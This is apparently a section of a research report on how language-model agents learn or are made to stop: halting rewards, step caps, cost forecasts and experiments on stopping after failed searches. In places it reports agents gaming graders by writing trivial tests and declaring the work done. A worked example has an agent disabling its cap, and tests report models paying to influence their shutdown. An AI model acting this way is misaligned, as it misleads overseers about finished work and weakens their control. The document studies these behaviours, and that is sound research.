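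Training can reduce the penalty for computation directly, without estimating it from sampled returns, because the expected number of refinements can be calculated from the halting probabilities. Only the benefit of thinking longer has to be learned from experience. The expected number of steps would be harder to calculate for an agent, because the probability of stopping later depends on what the tools return.

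The trained policies used 3.3 refinements on average across twelve tasks. Adaptive halting scored higher than each task's best fixed number of refinements on seven tasks, with a statistically clear difference on three, and lower on four. The worst result was on a task with rare failures, where adaptive halting scored 0.592 and always refining once scored 0.634. In an ablation on two other tasks, most of the gain appeared to come from adaptive halting, but the adaptive version also used more refinements, so the extra computation may explain part of the gain.

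### Stopping when the expected check is satisfied

All of these methods try to make the model follow the reward more closely, which is a problem if the reward is wrong about when the work is done. Fu describes this problem in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, based on experience training large coding agents. In its reasoning, the agent guesses which tests the evaluation will run. It then writes a couple of easy ones, makes them pass and declares the task finished without covering edge cases or meeting the actual requirement.

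The agent does just enough to satisfy the grader it expects, without tampering with anything. Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes. Fu takes an extreme example from DeepMind's work on a training method called MONA. An agent writes a test checking that an empty list as input gives an empty list as output, then writes a program that returns an empty list for every input. The test is correct and the program passes it.

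When each step carries a penalty, the best policy under the reward can be to stop once the grader is likely to accept the work, even if the work probably doesn't meet the requirement. Suppose that after two steps the grader would accept the work with probability 0.95, but the work meets the requirement with probability 0.40. Ten more steps would raise these probabilities to 0.97 and 0.85. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, continuing changes the expected reward by 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08 and the expected true value by 0.45 − 0.10 = +0.35, so a perfectly trained agent stops after two steps even though continuing would produce more value.

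The loss has a simple limit. Let e(t) be the amount by which the grader overestimates the work after t steps. If the agent stops at T because that maximises the measured value minus cost, and the truly best stopping point is T*, then

true loss ≤ e(T) − e(T*)

In the example, the grader overestimates by 0.55 after two steps and by 0.12 after twelve, so the loss can be at most 0.43. The actual loss is 0.35. An error that is the same at every step cancels out, so the loss comes from overestimating half-finished work more than finished work, as a shallow test suite usually does. Better credit assignment can't reduce this loss, since the formula already assumes that the agent optimises the measured reward perfectly.

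Fu reports that a crude loop forcing the agent to keep working helps a lot in practice, as do better examples for fine-tuning. For other remedies, Fu looks to training data, reward design and monitoring. The loop gives the agent more steps but no reason to use them well, because the reward stays the same. Better examples can change the habit of stopping early, but further reinforcement learning with the same shallow grader would presumably bring it back. Of these remedies, only changing the reward affects when stopping gives the agent a higher reward than continuing.

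Adding more tests may not be enough for that. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at the work of early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Code that worked often still couldn't be used as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Fu finds that early stopping tends to get worse in larger and more capable models, and *The Verification Horizon*, a study of rewards for coding agents, concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the model improves. A grader that was strict enough at the start of training may therefore be too easy to satisfy by the end.

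## What separates a model that stops itself from one that is stopped?

A model can end a run itself without judging its progress. For example, a coding agent might declare its work finished once a few easy tests pass, and so stop at the wrong point.

Take the perfume question again, and suppose an agent answers it after two searches. Four different agents could produce that run:

| | The model ends the run | The harness ends the run |
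|---|---|---|
| The ending follows a number | The model has a habit of answering after two searches | The harness allows two searches, then forces an answer |
| The ending follows the evidence | The model answers because the second passage names McComb | The harness checks each passage for a town and state, and forces an answer when it finds them |

The four transcripts look alike on this question. On a question that needs four searches, both agents in the top row stop too early, while both in the bottom row keep searching.

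Stopping is enforced when the harness ends the run, and internalised when the model chooses the stop action with no outside rule forcing it. Internalised stopping is value-sensitive only if the model's decision depends on the expected benefit and the cost of the next step.

Either the model or the harness can end a run, with or without using evidence about the work, and all four combinations exist in practice. Jin and colleagues' harness enforces a fixed limit of four actions. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one coding model on randomly placed stops, and it ended its own runs without regard to the state of the code. They trained another on stops placed after two passing test runs, and it ended its own runs based on evidence. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a harness for agents that revise a draft in rounds, which decides whether to continue based partly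 on how much the meaning of the text has changed since the previous draft.

An outside rule can also respond to the penalty for taking more steps. StreamStop, the component Oh and Lee built to cut off a model's reasoning, responds to the discount factor that a user sets, while the reasoning model stays the same. Sensitivity to the penalty therefore does not prove that the model itself has learned to weigh it against the benefit of continuing.

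### Budgets in the prompt and predictors outside the model

Suppose the prompt allows ten searches and the model answers after the tenth. This counts as internalised stopping because the model took the stop action itself, but the user set the limit. Obeying such a limit is useful because the model can plan around it, for example by choosing the three most useful searches when only three remain. But the limit doesn't depend on whether an eleventh search would have helped enough to justify running it.

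In *AGENTSTOP*, Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) leave the agent unchanged and add a small predictor made of decision trees. After a chosen step, the predictor estimates the run's chance of success, and the harness ends the run if the estimate is too low. The predictor uses the ten least probable tokens at each step, the number of tokens written, and how much each step repeats the one before, all of which are by-products of generating the text.

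Pham and colleagues ran Qwen3 models on a laptop and measured the energy that failed runs wasted. With the 30-billion-parameter models, the predictor cut this waste by roughly 15–20% and lost less than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. For the coding agent, which solved 94 of 500 tasks, that means at most four lost solutions. The predictor achieved these savings even though it ranked a successful run above a failed one only 60–70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it did no better than chance and brought no gain over simple baselines.

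No coding run succeeded after step 60, although the harness allowed 100 steps. On this data, a cap of 60 would have removed some of the waste without losing any solutions. Pham and colleagues left the later steps out of their calculation to avoid inflating the predictor's savings.

A halted run counts as a failure in this set-up, so stopping is worth zero. The harness should therefore end a run when its chance of success is smaller than the cost of finishing it. A fixed threshold on the chance of success approximates this rule if runs have similar costs left. However, the predictor doesn't prevent surplus work, because an agent that keeps searching after it has the right answer still has a high chance of success, and the harness lets it continue.

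In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues get the forecast from the agent's own model. They record a complete run without a budget, replay it up to each step, add a summary of what the agent has used so far, and ask the model how much more it will need. The model gives a lower and an upper bound, or answers that the task is impossible. A fixed rule ends the run at the first "impossible" answer.

They tested five models on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, search questions, coding and the warehouse simulation described earlier. A false alarm is when a model answers "impossible" at some point in a run that goes on to succeed.

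| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

The rule lowered success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings count only tokens from the run itself, not those used to request forecasts. They were largest in coding and the warehouse, and close to zero on search questions, where runs usually end before the model judges the task infeasible. The models also tended to make that judgment late. After using 60% of the budget on a run that would fail, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time.

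Training improved the model's yes-or-no forecast of whether a task was feasible more easily than its estimates of the remaining cost. On Sokoban, fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Its intervals contained the true remaining cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This coverage rate reached 57% on search questions and 78.5% in the warehouse in Lin and colleagues' extended results, although their summary gives 47% as the ceiling. Coverage depends on how wide the intervals are. Training on intervals 1,000 tokens wide gave over 90% coverage on Sokoban, where the whole budget was 2,500 tokens. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning failed because the model either called every task impossible or produced invalid output.

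An agent should continue only if the expected benefit exceeds the remaining cost, so even a perfect forecast of that cost isn't enough to decide whether to stop. If the task is impossible, the expected benefit is zero and the agent should stop whatever the remaining cost.

In this design, the rule ends the run and the model only supplies a forecast. But if training rewarded the model for what happens after it declares a task impossible, the declaration would in effect be a stop action. The distinction is also unclear in Russo and colleagues' work. When their reward fixes the value of stopping at zero, the network needs no stop action. It only chooses measurements, and a fixed comparison ends the run when even the best measurement has a negative value. The network never chooses to stop, but it has learned everything the comparison depends on.

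### When a learned rule beats a fixed limit

A simple alternative to all these methods is to give every task the same limit. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compares this with a learned stopping rule for reasoning models that use no tools. Both rules stop the model from outside without changing it, so the comparison isolates the effect of what each rule uses to decide when to stop.

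One of Dong and colleagues' test questions gives the ratio and the sum of two people's ages and asks how old one of them will be in ten years. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens. When the researchers made it answer earlier, it answered 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and the correct 109 from 512 onwards. Their learned stopping rule collects provisional answers like these at up to 14 points. A small classifier then uses the model's confidence, the stability of its answers and the number of tokens used so far to decide whether to stop.

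Dong and colleagues calibrated both rules to the same risk. Under each rule, the model could get at most 5% of all questions wrong by stopping early when full reasoning would have got them right. The table gives the share of tokens the learned rule saved minus the share the fixed limit saved.

| Benchmark | Models | Learned minus fixed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH-500, mathematics | Two Qwen3 models | +10.4 to +17.0 |
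| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | Two Qwen3 models | +7.0 and +14.6 |
| MATH-500 | Two DeepSeek-R1 distillations | −4.1 and −6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice in many subjects | All four | −4.4 to −14.3 |

Over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the learned rule saved 22.7% of tokens and the fixed limit 20.5%.

On MMLU-Pro, the models get 18–41% of questions wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on these does not reduce accuracy. A fixed limit cuts off every long one, while the learned rule often lets the model continue until there are signs of a settled answer. On mathematics, Qwen3 gets only 3–8% of questions wrong with full reasoning. GPQA-Diamond also has many questions that the models get wrong, but in a tenth of those they eventually get right, the answer settles only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A fixed limit must be high enough to allow for these and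 saves under 5%, whereas the learned rule can stop sooner on the others.

The training target matters here, as it did for choosing tools. When Dong and colleagues trained the classifier to predict whether the current answer was correct, it scored 11.3–22.6 points below the fixed limit on MMLU-Pro. The version in the table predicts whether stopping now would lose a question that full reasoning gets right. The two targets differ only when the current answer and the answer from full reasoning are both wrong. In those cases, the correctness target discourages stopping even though continuing would not correct the answer.

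Which rule does better also depends on conditions that a user might change. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better rule switched at least once as the permitted loss rose from 5% to 20%. Requesting provisional answers costs money if the service has to reread the transcript each time. On mathematics with Qwen3, the learned rule's lead disappeared once rereading a token cost about 3–8% as much as writing one. At 25%, a plausible rate for a service without caching, the fixed limit was better everywhere unless the learned rule requested provisional answers less often.

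These results concern reasoning length, and an agent's next search can bring in new information, which further reasoning can't. Still, they show why a learned stop shouldn't be judged only against an unlimited run. Four simple rules that each use a single signal, such as confidence, would have looked useful in that comparison, but when calibrated together they saved less than the fixed limit in 13 of the 15 combinations.

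### What a cap guarantees

A cap also has an advantage that no trained stop can match, because it limits every single run. If a run starts with budget B and every step uses at least c_min of it, the number of steps N satisfies

N ≤ B / c_min, rounded down

A run with a $0.20 budget and a minimum cost of $0.01 per step ends within 20 steps. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves this, provided that nothing refills the budget, every step has a positive minimum cost c_min, and the remaining budget can't fall below zero. The proof only requires subtracting c_min once per step. It assumes nothing about the model except that it can't tamper with the harness, so the bound holds even for a model that would never stop by itself.

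The same paper lists the loopholes: free steps, zero-cost cycles, and budgets that regenerate. A harness allows free steps if it counts tool calls but not reasoning against the budget. The budget regenerates if the harness grants a new one whenever the agent summarises its history. Many harnesses limit tool calls and tokens separately, and *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) proves a similar bound for that case. The proof requires every round to use at least a fixed minimum of either tool calls or tokens.

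Turning a step limit into a spending limit requires a maximum cost per step, not a minimum. *λ_A* (2026) gives the example of 20 steps at $0.01 per model call, which cost at most $0.20 whether or not the model chooses to stop. In practice, steps get more expensive as the transcript grows. If the first step reads 1,000 tokens and each later step reads 1,000 more than the one before, the twentieth reads 20,000. Multiplying this maximum by the 20 steps gives a bound of 400,000 tokens, although the run reads only 210,000.

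### Why a price guarantees nothing by itself

A price per step sets no such limit, because a large enough expected benefit outweighs it. Suppose each step costs $0.05. If a correct answer is worth $1, a step has to raise the chance of success by five percentage points to be worth taking. If the answer is worth $1,000, a rise of 0.005 points is enough. An agent that expects 0.01 points from every step will keep going. After 1,000 steps it has spent $50 and, if its expectation was right, raised its chance of success by ten percentage points, which is worth $100.

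If the expectation was wrong and the steps added nothing, the agent has wasted the $50 and still doesn't stop. A budget of $5 would have ended the run after 100 steps in either case. The bound that Hay and colleagues proved doesn't help much here, because it limits only the average number of steps, applies only to an optimal agent, and grows with the value of success. The limit of 12 steps in the earlier example becomes 12,000 when the answer is worth $1,000. A trained model isn't optimal, and the price of each step is deducted only from its reward during training.

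The cap's weakness is that it ends good and bad runs at the same step. For example, a cap of one hundred steps would stop a coding agent that had just found the bug and could raise its chance of success from 0.10 to 0.80 with one more command. It would also stop, at the same step, an agent that had repeated the same failing command fifty times. In the earlier example of a hard task that only the eighth step can solve, an agent capped at seven steps incurs nearly the whole cost and gets no benefit.

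Some of this loss comes from how the harness ends the run. With the cap Yang and colleagues evaluated, a run that reached the limit submitted nothing. Pham and colleagues' harness instead gives the agent one extra step in which it must answer, so the run keeps what it has already achieved. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends recording why a run ended. Its harness reports DONE if an independent check has passed and HALT if the budget ran out first, so nobody mistakes an exhausted budget for finished work.

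A designer can use a cap and a learned stop together, because the cap's guarantee doesn't depend on what the model does. The run ends at whichever point comes first:

number of steps = the smaller of the model's own stopping point and B / c_min

When the cap is well above the usual run length, the model ends most runs itself, and the cap ends those the model fails to stop. *Semantic Early-Stopping* combines an evidence rule with a cap on rounds in this way, and its proof that the loop ends relies only on the cap. It conjectures, but does not prove, that successive drafts change less and less. The cap also needs to be loose during training, because a tight one can leave the model with lasting habits.

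Dong and colleagues found that combining their learned stopping rule with a hard cap saved 5.5 points less on average than using the better of the two rules alone. They attribute this to the limited choice of cap lengths and to a stricter statistical test, used because there were more candidates.

### Accepting an outside stop

The per-step net reward makes an agent indifferent to being stopped only when it would have stopped anyway. In the running example with a per-step penalty of 0.05, an agent that hasn't yet taken a step can expect to gain 0.22 from the next two, and it loses that gain if the harness ends the run now. If one extra step would disable the cap, an agent that maximises its reward would take that step, because it would still come out 0.17 ahead after the extra penalty. Once it has taken the two useful steps, it loses nothing by being interrupted.

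*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a training method with nearly the opposite aim. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on work by Thornley, want agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths but still do as well as possible within each length. Such an agent has no reason to delay its own shutdown. Their reward is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories. The agent plays the same situation many times, and in round i it receives

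d^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (score / best possible score for a run of that length)

where d is a number between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose there are two lengths, d is 0.9, and the agent chose the long run in all of the first three rounds. In round four, a perfect long run earns 0.9^1.5 = 0.85, and a perfect short run earns 0.9^−1.5 = 1.17. The agent does best by choosing both lengths equally often and performing well in each.

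Cullen and colleagues first tried this on small agents that collect coins in a grid, then on two language models with about 8 billion parameters each. The training prompts offered a good and a bad option for both a short and a long run. A further test, of a kind the models hadn't seen in training, let them accept a lower score at every run length to make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so raised the expected score overall, because longer runs score more.

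| | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% → 48.7% | 78.9% → 50.2% |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% → 30% | 42% → 23% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

After training, both models almost always picked the good option for whichever length they chose. They also became about half as likely to give something up to influence shutdown. Llama overgeneralised by avoiding influence over shutdown even when using it would have improved its score at every length. In both tests the models chose between described options, so the results don't cover an agent that works with tools over many steps and comes across a way to avoid shutdown.

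DReST can't teach an agent when its work is done, because it measures performance relative to the length of the run. In the running example, the best two-step run and the best four-step run both count as perfect. After charges they earn 0.62 and 0.57, and an agent that alternates between them averages 0.595, so neutrality slightly lowers its average reward. A designer who wanted both properties could apply the step price to the time until the agent submits its answer, and DReST to the time until someone shuts it down. If submitting the answer also ends the run, those two times are the same and the rewards conflict.

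## Which experiments could tell the two apart?

An agent's success rate and average run length can't show why it stops. Suppose training cuts an agent's average run from eight steps to five with no loss of success. The agent may have learned to recognize when another step isn't worth taking, but a habit of answering after five steps or a stated limit of five would give the same average.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report a real case of this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B a search tool that sometimes failed. In one condition, they told the model how many actions it had. In another, they didn't, and the harness forced an answer once the model had judged five results in a row useless. The model answered 46.4% of questions correctly in the first condition, with 3.9 tool calls per question, and 47.4% in the second, with 4.1. But when the tool never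 recovered, the model typically answered on its eighth and last action in the first condition, because of the action limit, and on its sixth in the second, because of the five useless results.

### A search tool that fails on purpose

The questions come from HotpotQA, where most questions need two facts. Each question has its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which contain those facts. The agent can search, look up a keyword or finish with an answer, and it can take at most eight actions. Zhang and colleagues make the tool fail by replacing its result with a paragraph from another question's knowledge base. They use six patterns: the tool never fails, always fails, fails on only the first one, two or three results, or fails from the third result onwards. The agent loses questions if it always gives up at the first bad result, because the tool sometimes recovers, but it wastes actions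 on a tool that doesn't recover if it never gives up.

To learn how the agent judges each result, the researchers copy the conversation, ask the model for one word (USEFUL or USELESS) in the copy, and then discard the copy so the question can't affect the run. Every model whose judgments they recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most models called a paragraph with a needed fact useful 77–98% of the time when they first saw it, so they weren't just calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B called such paragraphs useful only 57% of the time.

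The models rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B went on to answer 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B 1 of 282, Qwen2.5-7B 3 of 122 and Qwen3-32B 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 1 of 284, but it got 114 right when the harness made it answer at that point.

The basic prompt mentioned neither the limit nor that an unanswered question counts as wrong, so further searching could have been reasonable given what the model had been told. But for the three smallest models, answering after the fifth useless result succeeded 15–17% of the time, while continuing to search succeeded at most 7% of the time and used about 2.5 more calls.

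### Comparing histories at the same step

Zhang and colleagues had planned to compare how often an agent answers after four or five failed results with how often it answers after one or two. But when the tool fails from the start, more failures also mean that more time has passed. In a simulation, an agent that always answered on its sixth action, whatever it had seen, scored +0.50.

They therefore introduced a time-matched contrast, which compares two kinds of history with the same number of results:

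- (a) the agent judged every result useless
- (b) the agent judged the latest result useless, but an earlier one useful

After five results, history (a) is five useless results, and one version of (b) is useless, useful, useless, useless, useless. An agent that goes by the clock answers equally often in both. If p_a(t) and p_b(t) are the shares of agents that answer after t results in each kind of history, the contrast is

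Δ = weighted average over t = 3 to 6 of [p_a(t) − p_b(t)]

The weight for each step t is n_a·n_b / (n_a + n_b), where n_a and n_b are the numbers of histories of each kind at that step, so steps where both kinds are common count for more. The contrast leaves out the final action because it is the last chance to answer. In (b), the most recent useful result can't be the first one, because the two histories would then hardly differ.

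Zhang and colleagues checked both measures on simulated agents whose stopping rules they knew:

| Simulated agent | Original index | Time-matched contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at the deadline | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always answers on action 6 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Grows likelier to answer with time | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Answers after 3 useless results in a row | +0.39 | +1.00 |
| Answers after 5 useless results in a row | +0.44 | +0.38 |
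| Answers after 7 useless results in a row | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The size of the contrast doesn't measure how good an agent is. An agent that waits for five useless results has a smaller contrast than one that waits for three, because it still doesn't answer after three or four results in either kind of history. An agent that waits for seven has a contrast of zero, because the contrast covers at most six results.

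### What moved the stop

The next table shows the contrast for four open models. In the last column, the harness forces the model to finish after five useless judgments in a row. In the "price" column, the prompt states the limit, a price of 0.05 per call (as in the running example), and a value of 1 for a correct answer.

| Model | Unaided | Limit stated | Limit and price stated | Rule stated in the prompt | Rule enforced |
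|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

All four unaided models scored below zero. When told the rule, the models complied only partially at best, and telling them the per-step cost moved only the largest model in the right direction. When Zhang and colleagues compared histories within the same question, neither of that model's positive scores was statistically clear. The three smaller models still scored between −0.14 and −0.24 when the conversation included a running count of useless judgments and asked them to weigh whether to continue, so losing count doesn't explain their failure.

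With the penalty stated, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 98.5% of the questions where the tool never worked. Over all six patterns it got 66.3% right, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule on the same questions, partly because the later runs had fewer formatting errors. The penalty made it stop, but it did not use the tool's failures to decide when, since at a given step it was no more likely to answer after a long run of failures than after a short one.

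Turning on reasoning mode had a similar effect on Qwen3-32B. The model answered 97% of questions when the tool failed permanently, up from 11% without reasoning, and its success over four of the patterns rose from 46.4% to 54.0%. These gains may not reflect better judgment about when to stop, because when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result. Its contrast was +0.01, with a wide interval from −0.18 to +0.17.

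Doubling the deadline separates agents that the averages can't. Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from 8 actions to 16 and looked at the questions where the tool never worked:

| Model and condition | Typical action at which it answers | Tool calls | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, limit stated | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 9.0% → 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, limit stated | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 5.7% → 5.0% |
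| Qwen3-8B, limit stated | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 20.3% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, limit stated | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 33.0% → 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rule enforced | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.2 | 14.3% → 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, rule enforced | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.5 | 15.3% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, rule enforced | 6 → 6 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 26.7% → 29.0% |

The three smaller models moved their answers to the new deadline and roughly doubled their calls, with no benefit. Qwen3-32B moved its answer by only one action but still made 46% more calls.

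Another control tested whether the timing of the forced answer matters. The harness still forced an answer after five "useless" signals in a row, but the signals were drawn at random at each model's usual rate. Real judgments beat random ones by 1.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.1 for Qwen3-8B, so basing the timing on evidence helped, though sometimes only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 19.2% unaided to 22.6% with random signals and 23.7% with real ones, so about three quarters of its gain came from simply being made to answer. A crude detector that marked a result useless if it contained few of the question's words did about as well as the model's own judgment.

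Zhang and colleagues had defined the contrast after seeing earlier results on the same questions, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. They therefore fixed their predictions, in their own document rather than an outside registry, before running 300 new questions. The unaided models scored −0.09 to −0.03 and the enforced rule +0.30 to +0.35, and all nineteen tests came out as predicted. The pattern also held on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, where the enforced rule raised success by 13 to 20 points.

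### A search-trained agent and a partial exception

None of the models so far had been trained specifically to search, but Zhang and colleagues also ran the released version of *Search-R1*, which Jin and colleagues trained to do so by reinforcement learning. When the search tool never worked, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used its whole search budget on 45%.

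The judgments couldn't be used for the contrast because 89% of real results were also judged useless. Zhang and colleagues instead took questions where the tool failed from the start and questions where it failed from the third result on, and compared them at the same action. This comparison needs no judgments because the experimenter decides when the tool fails. *Search-R1* scored −0.03 (interval −0.07 to +0.01), so it answered no more often after the longer failure.

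That is evidence against the idea that training on outcomes alone teaches an agent to stop using a useless source. It has little bearing on a per-step net reward, because Jin and colleagues didn't penalize searches or train with a broken tool. The early answers may be a habit from training, where the default limit was four actions.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model whose stopping partly followed the evidence. It scored +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.18) on the version based on when the tool failed. The enforced rule itself scores only +0.08 to +0.19 on that version for the open models, so this result is stronger than it looks next to the earlier table. Even so, the unaided model used up its whole budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule stepped in during a separate run. The test covered only 100 questions, and Zhang and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

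### What the contrast leaves open

The highest scores all come from runs that the harness ended. A positive contrast shows that stopping follows the evidence, but it can't show whether the agent or the harness does the stopping. To find out, an experimenter has to switch off the harness's stopping rule.

A negative contrast is ambiguous as well, because useful evidence can be a good reason to stop. Suppose an agent has seen five results, a step costs 0.05, and nothing after the next step would help:

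| History | Chance of success now | After one more search | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five useless results | 0.15 | 0.17 | Answer |
| One of two facts found, then useless results | 0.30 | 0.50 | Search |
| Both facts found, then useless results | 0.90 | 0.91 | Answer |

An ideal agent scores +1 if every history of type (b) contains one fact, and 0 if every one contains both. After only three useless results, another search may still be worthwhile because the tool often recovers. In that case, the ideal agent scores −1 when this history is compared with one that contains both facts. The sign of the score therefore depends on how much of the question the earlier useful result answered.

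Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two influences with a regression. It estimates how much each further useless result changes the probability of answering, holding constant the action number, the failure pattern and whether an earlier result was useful. Each further useless result lowered that probability by 1 to 2 percentage points for the three smaller models, but raised it by 15 to 17 points under the enforced rule. An earlier useful result raised it by 8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by about 1 point for the other two. So answering on good evidence explains part of Qwen2.5-7B's negative score, but none of the three models stops because useless results have accumulated.

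The contrast also doesn't distinguish a sensible threshold from an arbitrary one. Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of five because it worked best on development questions where the tool recovered after at most three failures. When they let the tool recover after five failures instead, enforcing the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%, because it forced an answer just before the tool began to work. The rule still depended on the evidence, but it didn't account for the value of the next step.

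Simulated failures are also easier to spot than many real ones. When the failed results were wrong paragraphs on the right topic, the models called 84–97% of them useless. They answered after five such judgments on 2–23% of questions, so the gap between judging results useless and acting on that judgment shrank somewhat but remained. The study doesn't cover partial or outdated answers, which real tools can also return.

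### What each kind of agent should do

Whether the model ends the run and whether it weighs the benefit of going on are separate questions that need separate tests. The table gives the expected change in the stopping point for five policies. "Enforced" means that a harness applies an evidence rule like the one above.

| Change | Habit | Deadline | Fixed evidence rule | Value-sensitive | Enforced |
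|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness rule and stated limit removed | None | Stop disappears, or a habit remains | None | None | Stop disappears |
| Stated deadline doubled | None | Moves to the new deadline | None | None, if the old deadline left room for every worthwhile step | None |
| More useless evidence at the same step | None | None | Earlier | Earlier, if the next step now promises less | Earlier |
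| Price per step raised | None | None | None | Earlier | None, unless the harness uses the price |
| Price and value of success both multiplied by ten | None | None | None | None | None |

The only way to show whether the model stops by itself is to remove both the harness rule and the stated limit. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, for example, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) remove the running budget counter at test time but still state the total budget and enforce it, so their test doesn't show whether the agent would stop by itself.

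Doubling the deadline can also change when a value-sensitive agent stops, if the old limit was too short. In the earlier example of a task that only the eighth step can solve, an agent with seven steps should give up at once, and an agent with fourteen should carry on. The test therefore needs tasks where the original limit already allowed every step worth taking.

Changing the per-step penalty distinguishes a value-sensitive agent from one with a fixed evidence rule. The last row checks whether a model is merely reacting to large or alarming numbers. Multiplying both the penalty and the value of success by ten doesn't change how much a step must raise the chance of success to be worth taking, so the model should stop at the same point. A model that stops earlier when only the penalty rises, and at the same point as before when both rise, is responding to the ratio. A model that stops out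 of habit also passes the last row, so the row is informative only for models that have already reacted to the penalty alone.

These price tests work only if the model is given the price. Suppose training used a price of 0.05 throughout and the prompt never mentioned it. The model may have learned the best policy for 0.05, but changing the price in the scoring program changes nothing the model reads, so its behaviour can't change either. The model could therefore be value-sensitive at its training price and still fail the test. Ni and colleagues likewise have to adjust their probe's stopping rule whenever the price changes.

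Testing whether an agent's behaviour changes with cost requires new runs at each cost setting. Rescoring old runs only shows what the old behaviour would have cost under the new setting. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that can ask a language model for advice.

The same paper describes a useful control, a task on which help adds nothing. In a large grid world, an agent that never asked for advice had an average return of 0.75. A learned gate reached the same return with 90.4 calls, and subtracting 0.01 per call leaves −0.154. On tasks that an agent can solve alone, a value-sensitive policy should make almost no calls.

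Some tasks have a known best stopping point for every per-step penalty, so it doesn't have to be estimated. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses one such task, a variant of Weitzman's boxes. Exactly one box contains a prize, each box's probability of containing it is known, and every check multiplies the final reward by γ. The best policy is to commit to a box once its probability exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

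With three boxes at probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an agent should commit at once if γ is 0.5. If γ is 0.7, it should check the first box and, if that is empty, commit to the second, whose probability has risen to 0.75. If γ is 0.9, it should also check the second box when the first is empty. The right stopping point therefore changes with γ even when the evidence is the same. Because the penalty for checking is a percentage of the reward, this task can't test what happens when penalty and value rise together.

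### A design that could decide the question

The following design is this report's proposal, not a published experiment. It trains the same search model in five ways and tests all five versions under identical conditions. "Tight" means a cap of four actions during training, and "loose" means a cap high enough that runs almost never reach it.

| Reward | Training cap | Expected at test if the net reward teaches value-sensitive stopping |
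|---|---|---|
| Per-step net reward | Loose | Stops by itself, and the stop moves with evidence and price |
| Per-step net reward | Tight | Uses evidence in the first few steps, but may keep a habit of stopping near four |
| Outcome reward | Loose | Takes many surplus steps, and the stated price has little effect |
| Outcome reward | Tight | Stops near four out of habit, or runs on |
| Net reward with shuffled benefits | Loose | Stops by itself, but at the same step whatever the evidence |

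Every prompt would state a penalty per step and a value for a correct answer, and both would vary during training. No prompt would mention the cap. The models trained on outcome rewards would get the same numbers in their prompts, so that differences in wording couldn't explain the results, but the penalty wouldn't affect their reward.

The third version differs from the first in both adding a penalty and assigning credit to individual steps. A sixth version could subtract the total penalty once, at the end of the run. It has the same best policy as the per-step version, so any difference between their results would come from how training assigns credit.

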